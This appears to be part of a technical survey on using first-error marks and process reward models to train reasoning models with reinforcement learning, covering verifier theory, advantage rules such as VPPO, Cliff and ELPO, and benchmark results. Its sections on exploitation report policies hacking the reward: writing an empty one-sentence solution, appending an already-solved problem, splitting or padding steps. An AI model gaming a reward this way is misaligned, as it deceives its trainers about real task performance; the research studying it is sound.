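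Human marks still seem useful when combined with other data. Gan and colleagues took a fifth of PRM800K and added three outcome-labeled solutions for each human-marked solution. Their PRM scored 65.8 on *ProcessBench* with both kinds of label, 58.3 with the marks alone and 56.2 with the outcomes alone. Reinforcement learning guided by a conventional PRM trained only on that fifth gave an average accuracy of 59.0%, slightly below the untrained policy's 59.2%. Ordinary GRPO reached 63.0%, and training with their own PRM reached 65.4%.

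One could test whether experts still label better than models by having both mark the same current solutions, then training identical reward models on the two sets of marks. Until someone does this, the evidence favours a strong model over old human labels on problems that the model can solve. Little can be inferred from it about problems where only an expert can recognise the error.

### How many marks are enough

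Balcan and colleagues address this question with learning theory. They define a *verifier* as a rule that accepts or rejects each step given the steps before it. Its first rejection is its first-error mark. Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and an expert correctly marks m randomly drawn trajectories. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the marks. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate will be wrong on at most a share ε of new trajectories from the same source, provided that

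m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A candidate that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time agrees with all m marks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m marks is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 5%, 337 marks are enough, and doubling the number of candidates adds only 14.

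For infinite sets of verifiers, the bound replaces ln|H| with d log T, where T is the maximum length of a trajectory and d is the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. The number of marks needed is then on the order of

(1/ε) × (d log T + log(1/δ)).

Longer trajectories therefore add little to the number of marks needed. Going from 50 steps to 500 multiplies the first term by about 1.6, although each mark would take an expert far longer. The bounds don't predict how many marks a real PRM needs, because a large neural network is so flexible that the formula gives an enormous number, and because experts' marks are not perfect.

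The guarantee also no longer holds if a policy uses the verifier to revise its work. If the verifier marks step 6 as wrong, the policy can keep rewriting the step until a version passes. If the verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong version, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions will pass. The revised trajectories also no longer come from the source that the expert sampled.

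*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed source. Its verifier receives trajectories in any order, even one chosen to cause mistakes, predicts the first error in each and is then given the true answer. Naming step 9 of the theatre solution is a *soundness mistake*, because the verifier flags the error too late and so accepts a wrong step. If it names step 3, it flags too early and rejects a correct step, which the paper calls a *completeness mistake*.

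If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that are still consistent with the evidence. Each mistake then eliminates about half of them, so the total number of mistakes is on the order of log|H|. If the verifier must never make a soundness mistake, it has to flag a step whenever even one remaining candidate rejects it. Each false alarm may eliminate only that candidate, so for some sets H the total can reach |H| − 1.

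Allowing even a few late flags greatly lowers the paper's bound on the total number of mistakes. For 1,000 candidates, the bound is 999 with no soundness mistakes allowed, 44 with one and 18 with two.

Completeness mistakes, in which the verifier rejects a correct step, often do little harm when the policy can try again. If a policy has an even chance of writing each correct next step, it completes ten steps without an error about once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect verifier that rejects each wrong step immediately, it needs about 20 tries, two for each step. A false rejection adds some tries, but a false acceptance puts an error into the finished work, which is a reason to guide a search with a PRM that flags slightly too early.

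The theory also supports marking work the policy produces while the learned verifier guides it. *Verify to Amplify* proves that a verifier trained only on work produced under an expert's guidance can make many more soundness mistakes, because its own false alarms lead the policy to errors that were almost absent from the training data.

### Policies that exploit the reward model

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it rewards the policy for producing whatever the PRM wrongly accepts. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, with the score from one of two PRMs as the only reward. With Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, which looks for the first error and scores a solution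 by its weakest step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

To see what the Skywork PRM had been rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest remained after rewording, but it had not produced right answers either.

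This experiment is close to a worst case, because a small policy has few legitimate ways to earn reward on very hard problems. Rahman and colleagues got better results with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a PRM that explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict. When they used that verdict as the reward, average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from an answer key.

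They had to close several loopholes first. Without checks on the format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the PRM graded that one instead. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. In the theatre solution, splitting each of the nine other steps in two would raise the share of steps without the slip from 9 in 10 to 18 in 19. When they instead divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

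More first-error marks can help with some of these exploits. An expert who reads the current policy's highest-scoring solutions will find errors that the PRM has missed, and each mark becomes new training data. Marking false steps doesn't help with the empty solution, because it has none. The expert would have to mark the point where the missing work was due, or the reward would have to include a separate check that the solution reaches an answer.

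## Turning first-error marks into rewards for the policy

A team can compute the policy's advantages directly from the first-error mark on each rollout, without training a reward model to score every step. The mark only gives the error's location, so the team still has to decide how much credit the earlier steps deserve and whether to reinforce any part of a failed solution.

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at the same problem, each with ten steps of equal length. One attempt is correct. The other three first go wrong at steps 2, 5 and 9, so they begin with one, four and eight correct steps. GRPO gives every step of the correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and every step of the other three −0.58, regardless of where the first error occurs.

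### Partial credit for the whole solution

The smallest change to GRPO is to replace the zero reward for failure with partial credit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, have a judge model compare each failed solution with a reference solution and name the first error. If s is the share of steps before that error, the reward is

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − γ))),

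and a correct solution gets 1. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, which appear to be the paper's settings, the three failed attempts earn 0.02, 0.27 and 0.95.

Chen and colleagues apply this reward only when every attempt in a group fails, and only in the first three of 12 passes through the training problems. The example group has one success, so its advantages don't change. Without that success, the policy would learn nothing from the other three attempts under GRPO alone. The new reward would give them advantages of −1.00, −0.37 and +1.37.

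The policy now gets some signal, but it is crude because every step in an attempt still gets the same advantage. The attempt that fails at step 9 gets +1.37 even on the error, and the attempt that fails at step 5 gets −0.37 even on its four correct steps.

The same side effect appears in the paper's theory. Chen and colleagues analyse a problem with two steps, two options at each step and a judge that never errs. They prove that after every update, a policy trained with partial credit is more likely to solve the problem than one trained without it. After the first update, the probabilities are 29.0% and 28.2%. The whole gain comes from the first step, where the policy with partial credit chooses correctly 56% of the time instead of 53%. It does slightly worse at the second step, 52% against 53%, because partial credit also reinforces the wrong second step in solutions whose first step is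 right.

In experiments on five models, average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than with GRPO. The 2.5-point gain came from a single, best-tuned run of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers repeated the training four times with each of two other judges, accuracy averaged 64.9% and 64.6%, compared with 63.7% for GRPO. A majority vote over four judgements raised the 64.6% to 65.2%.

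Liu and colleagues retested the reward and got worse results. It scored below GRPO on two models without instruction training (32.4% against 33.7%, and 35.0% against 36.6%) and about the same on one with it (43.1% against 42.9%). They used a slightly different formula from an earlier version of the paper, with constants its authors emailed them. Under that formula, a failed solution with 80% correct steps earns about 0.000006, which is negligible next to the reward for a success. The retest may therefore be weak evidence about the version above.

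### Different advantages before and after the error

A rule that gives the correct prefix and the faulty suffix separate advantages can encourage good steps without also encouraging the error that follows them. Liu and colleagues do this in Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). They add a reward of α at the end of the correct prefix in each failed attempt. A token gets credit for any reward that comes at or after it, so its value is

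- 1 in a correct attempt,
- α in the correct prefix of a failed attempt,
- 0 from the first error onwards.

The advantage is this value minus the group's mean. VPPO computes the mean by averaging the values within each attempt, then averaging over attempts. With α = 0.5, the four attempts average 1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, so the group's mean is 0.41. VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can be small enough to inflate the advantages.

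Cliff, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from GRPO's two advantages, A₊ for correct attempts and A₋ for failed ones. Each token gets

- A₊ − b in a correct attempt,
- λA₊ − b in the correct prefix of a failed attempt,
- A₋ − b from the first error onwards.

The number λ sets how much credit the prefix gets, and b is set so that the average over all tokens is zero. Han and colleagues use λ = 0, which gives b = 0.19 in the example.

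| Method | Correct attempt | Steps before the error | Error and later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 1.54 | −0.19 | −0.77 |
| VPPO, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.09 | −0.41 |

(These figures leave out two refinements of VPPO, a trimmed prefix and a floor at zero. Its numbers are smaller partly because it skips the division.)

Cliff mildly discourages the correct prefixes, while VPPO mildly encourages them, because their starting values differ. Cliff starts a correct prefix at 0 and then subtracts b, which is positive here. VPPO starts it at 0.5, just above the group's mean of 0.41.

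The sign matters less for a correct step that successful attempts also contain. Suppose one successful attempt and three failed ones all begin with the same correct step. Under GRPO, the pushes on that step cancel out, since 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. They add up to +0.98 under Cliff and +0.85 under VPPO, so both methods reinforce the step. The two methods differ on a correct step that appears only in failed attempts, such as the opening of an unusual proof that the policy hasn't yet completed. VPPO makes that opening more likely, while Cliff makes it slightly less likely.

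How much VPPO encourages the correct steps before an error also depends on how well the group did. If three attempts were correct and the fourth failed at step 9, the mean reward would be 0.85 and the eight good steps would get an advantage of −0.35. Liu and colleagues tried raising any negative advantage on a correct prefix to zero. This helped the model with instruction training (44.8% against 44.0%) but hurt the two without it by about 0.7 points each. They suggest that a more capable model writes better prefixes, which deserve more protection.

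The methods differ most when every attempt fails. Without the correct attempt, VPPO would give the remaining prefixes +0.28 and the suffixes −0.22. Cliff would give them nothing, because A₊ and A₋ come from GRPO, and Cliff's judge skips such groups. Only VPPO and the partial credit of Chen and colleagues let the policy learn from first-error marks on problems it never solves.

#### How much this could help on hard problems

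Liu and colleagues prove that the benefit can be enormous in a simplified setting. Imagine a tree of H steps with two choices at each, where only one path leads to the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random, and the locator never errs. With an outcome reward, the expected number of attempts needed to learn a near-perfect policy is at least on the order of

2^H / (ηH),

where η is the learning rate. With a reward on the correct prefix, it is at most on the order of

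(H / (ηα)) × log(H/ε),

where ε is the failure rate that remains at the end. The requirement grows exponentially with length in one case and almost linearly in the other.

A random policy with a one-in-two chance of getting each step right completes 20 correct steps about once in a million attempts, and until then it learns nothing from an outcome reward. With a reward on the prefix, it soon learns the first step, because half of its attempts get that step right. It then learns the second, and so on.

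Outcome rewards work better on real problems than on this tree, because real problems usually have many valid solutions, a policy can recover from mistakes, and a pretrained model chooses far better than at random. The proof also leaves out the subtraction of the group's mean. It explains why prefix rewards should help most on long problems with rare successes, but doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

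An experiment on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition also supports this. For eight problems, a model failed in all 32 full attempts but succeeded at least once when it restarted from the correct prefix of a failed attempt. The reverse happened for one problem. However, the model had 32 tries from each prefix, or up to 1,024 per problem, so the extra tries may explain some of those successes.

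### Results in mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics. They used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to locate the first error, and applied it only to attempts with a wrong final answer. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks. It includes results for a version of GRPO that, like VPPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

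| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (instruction-trained) | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO beats GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, of which 0.3 to 0.4 comes from dropping the division. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the rest comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was about half a point.

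The researchers also tested an older rule that mixes a process reward model's average step score into the reward for the whole solution. This rule did worse than GRPO on all three models. A process reward model can therefore be good enough to locate errors even if its scores make poor rewards, which is consistent with the exploits that Tiwari and colleagues found.

Han and colleagues tested Cliff in 12 settings, combining two student models, three judges, and training on either mathematics or code. In their control, the same judge passes or fails each attempt, but every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Any lead Cliff has over this control should therefore come from the location of the error, not from better verdicts by the judge. The ranges below cover the three judges.

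| Student and task | GRPO | Judge's verdicts only | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.7% | 61.2–62.4% | 63.7–65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 24.2% | 24.8–25.5% | 25.6–26.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.8% | 49.9–50.2% | 50.9–51.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, code | 21.7% | 22.0–24.9% | 23.3–24.9% |

Cliff beat the control in 11 settings and tied it in the twelfth, where Phi-4-mini learned to code from the strongest judge. Averaged over all 12, it was 2.1 points ahead of GRPO and 1.4 points ahead of the control, so about two thirds of the gain came from the location of the first error. In code the lead was sometimes as small as half a point, which could be chance.

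No published work seems to compare Cliff directly with VPPO. The two studies used different locators, training problems and benchmarks, so Cliff's larger gains in mathematics don't show that its rule is better.

### Training agents that use tools

An agent that uses tools can make a mistake, see an error message and recover. In *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the first step from which the agent can no longer succeed, rather than the first error. Their method, Error-Localized Policy Optimization (ELPO), trains models that solve problems by running code.

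Like OmegaPRM, ELPO finds the step by binary search, but it does so during training and with only 16 rollouts per problem, counting each partial rerun as one. It collects a few failed attempts and picks the one in which the model's uncertainty rose most after it saw the tools' results. It then runs the binary search over that attempt's sequence of tool calls, sampling one to three completions from each midpoint.

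The completions form a tree, which is used to compute the advantages. Half of a step's advantage comes from comparing branches that share the same prefix. For example, if one of three completions from a midpoint succeeds, it gets +1.41 and the other two get −0.71. The other half comes from comparing whole attempts, as in GRPO.

The mark also changes how far a single update can go. GRPO normally stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen to 80% of what it was when the policy wrote the attempt. From the marked step onwards, ELPO keeps lowering it until it reaches 68.5%.

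With a 7-billion-parameter model, ELPO averaged 60.7% over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, compared with 51.2% for GRPO and 59.4% for DemyAgent, the strongest earlier method. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ELPO scored 72.6% and DemyAgent 71.9%. The gains over DemyAgent are small. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 48.1% to 45.8% when Liang and colleagues removed the halving search, to 43.4% without the tree-based advantages, and to 47.2% without the looser limit. The explicit mark thus seems to contribute less than the comparisons between branches that the search produces.

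The search agreed with a more thorough recoverability test on 66.8% of failed attempts. A random choice agreed on 32.6%, which suggests that a typical attempt had only about three steps to choose from. Longer agent runs would be harder. The search can also easily miss a recoverable prefix because it uses only three completions. If the policy succeeds from a prefix 20% of the time, all three fail in about half of cases. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they haven't tested the method on open web search or graphical interfaces, where tools respond less predictably.

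### How a policy can exploit the prefix

Any credit for a correct prefix encourages the policy to lengthen the prefix, even when the extra steps don't help solve the problem. The agents in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that browsed without buying are an extreme case. VPPO and Cliff had milder versions of this problem and address it in different ways.

#### Splitting steps

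VPPO has the policy number its steps, and the locator judges each numbered step as a unit. If a long step contains an error in its last line, the whole step counts as faulty. If the policy instead splits that step into five short ones, with the error in the fifth, the first four can count toward the rewarded prefix.

In the theatre solution, a policy might have written "the other seven rows hold 7 × 24 = 158" as one step. Putting "the other seven rows hold 7 × 24" in its own step adds a rewarded step without changing the mathematics. Splitting steps also helps locate the error, but the policy split them too much when Liu and colleagues rewarded the full prefix, and the number of steps per solution rose steeply during training. In one published example, it took 26 steps on a short algebra problem that a policy trained with the remedy below solved in four.

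The remedy is to leave the end of the prefix unrewarded. Small steps just before the error then earn nothing, so adding more of them there is pointless. Liu and colleagues tried three ways to choose how much to trim:

| Rewarded part of the prefix | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|
| All of it | 34.4% |
| All but a stretch equal to 10% of the solution | 34.5% |
| All but the last 200 tokens | 34.9% |
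| All but a stretch as long as the problem statement | 35.4% |

Trimming by the length of the problem statement worked best and kept the number of steps stable. It's not obvious why that length should work best, and the researchers don't expect it to be the best choice everywhere. One drawback of trimming is that trimmed steps get the same advantage as the error, even if they're correct. If trimming removed one step from each prefix in the example, the correct steps 1, 4 and 8 just before the three errors would each get an advantage of −0.38.

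The policy can game the share-of-steps reward in the same way, a problem Rahman and colleagues also encountered. In the attempt that fails at step 5, splitting each of the four correct steps in two would raise the reward from 0.27 to 0.67. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by using the reward only early in training and only for groups in which no attempt succeeded.

#### Padding before the hard part

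A similar exploit is possible without numbered steps. If correct tokens in a failed solution receive a positive advantage, a policy that can't do the hard part can still gain by writing more of the easy part first, for example by restating the problem or checking the same sum twice.

Cliff's λ controls this temptation. In the example, the advantage of a correct prefix turns positive once λ exceeds about 0.16. At λ = 1 it is 0.98, exactly as much as the steps of the correct attempt get. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with three values:

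| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Solutions were less accurate and 30% longer with λ = 1 than with λ = 0. A high α also reduced VPPO's accuracy, which was nearly the same for values from 0.3 to 0.7 but fell to 33.0% at 0.9, below GRPO's 33.7%.

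With λ = 0, a correct prefix has an advantage of −b, which discourages padding only when b is positive. If the correct attempt in the example had needed only five steps, b would be −0.03 and the correct prefixes would get an advantage of +0.03. Han and colleagues' argument that λ = 0 rules out padding applies to groups in which the update favours longer solutions overall, which are those with a positive b.

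Even with λ = 0, solutions grew somewhat longer than under GRPO. One cause is the rule itself, because a failed attempt always ends in its faulty suffix. The token that ends the answer therefore gets the full penalty, while many earlier tokens do not, and the policy learns to stop later. Some of the added length may be useful reasoning, since accuracy also rose.

Cliff treats an attempt that runs into the length limit as faulty from the first token. Such an attempt may contain no error, only an unfinished argument, in which case a locator would credit nearly all of it. Han and colleagues base the need for this rule on their analysis of length rather than on a training run without it.

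Chen and colleagues, by contrast, count a sound solution that was cut off among the most informative failures, and they give one with no errors a reward of about 0.99. This may suit a strong model that often runs out of space partway through a good argument. Keeping the rule throughout training would be risky, because a policy could earn almost full credit in an otherwise hopeless group without ever giving an answer.

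### What a misplaced mark does to the update

All of these rules depend on the mark being in the right place. In the earlier attempt that first goes wrong at step 5, the locator might mark step 3 or step 7 instead. The table shows the resulting advantages for the sound steps 3 and 4 and for the real error, with the other marks unchanged.

| Mark | VPPO: steps 3 and 4 | VPPO: error at step 5 | Cliff: steps 3 and 4 | Cliff: error at step 5 |
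|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 (too early) | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Step 5 (right) | 0.09 | −0.41 | −0.19 | −0.77 |
| Step 7 (too late) | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Marking the error too late is worse than marking it too early. Under VPPO, the error at step 5 then gets +0.06, so training makes it slightly more likely. Cliff still discourages the error, but much less than GRPO's −0.58 would.

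An early mark does some harm, though Liu and colleagues regard it as harmless because the reward still goes only to correct steps. Steps 3 and 4 lose their reward and get −0.39, a heavier penalty than the −0.25 they would get from GRPO without the division, and Cliff's −0.74 is heavier than GRPO's −0.58. But other attempts that contain the same sound steps can offset an unfair penalty, and training still discourages the real error.

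This asymmetry guided the choice of VPPO's locator settings. Its process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and VPPO marks the first step below a threshold as the first error. On faulty solutions from *ProcessBench*, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the share of exact marks only slightly, from 61% to 63%. Late marks fell from 15% to 7%, while early marks rose from 11% to 25%. At 0.8, another 4.5% of the solutions had no step below the threshold, and VPPO gives no prefix reward in such cases.

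Cliff instead instructs the judge to treat a step as correct when in doubt, which should produce more late marks and fewer early ones. This is reasonable with λ = 0, since an error in the prefix usually still gets a negative advantage. Under VPPO, the same instruction would reward mistakes more often. An expert who is unsure which of two steps to mark should therefore choose the earlier one if a rule like VPPO's will use the marks.

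Han and colleagues also tested how less reliable marks affect a full training run by no longer checking the judge's own solutions against the answer key. Accuracy in mathematics fell by less than one point with the strongest judge and by 1.4 to 2.6 points with the two weaker ones. For Phi-4-mini, the weaker judges then gave no benefit over GRPO, with accuracies of 49.7% and 48.3% against GRPO's 49.8%. A team without an answer key could thus do worse with a mediocre locator than with plain outcome rewards, if it had another way to get those rewards.

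### Marks from people

Models located the first error in all of these experiments. Chen and colleagues and Han and colleagues used general language models as judges, Liu and colleagues used a process reward model, and Liang and colleagues used sampled completions. Human marks were used only as test data for VPPO's threshold and for Cliff's judges.

No published experiment seems to have computed a policy's advantages directly from experts' marks. Uesato and colleagues came closest, but they used their annotators' marks to train a reward model, which then selected steps for the policy to imitate.

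The number of marks is one obstacle. Cliff's training runs for 200 updates, each using 12 attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of 153,600 attempts. If half of them failed and each mark took five minutes, experts would need 6,400 hours. Timing is another obstacle, because the advantages apply to attempts by the current policy. Training would have to stop after every update until the experts had read the next batch.

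Training on a fixed set of attempts would remove the wait, because experts could mark the set in advance and at their own pace. Chen and colleagues trained on a fixed set with a model as the judge. They sampled six solutions to each problem, kept only the groups in which all six failed, and trained on those with the share-of-steps reward. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training only on correct solutions raised it by 0.7 and 1.4 points. With expert marks, researchers could also use the same attempts to compare the experts' marks with a model's. But the marks describe the mistakes of the policy that produced the attempts, and a policy that has learned from them will start to make different ones.
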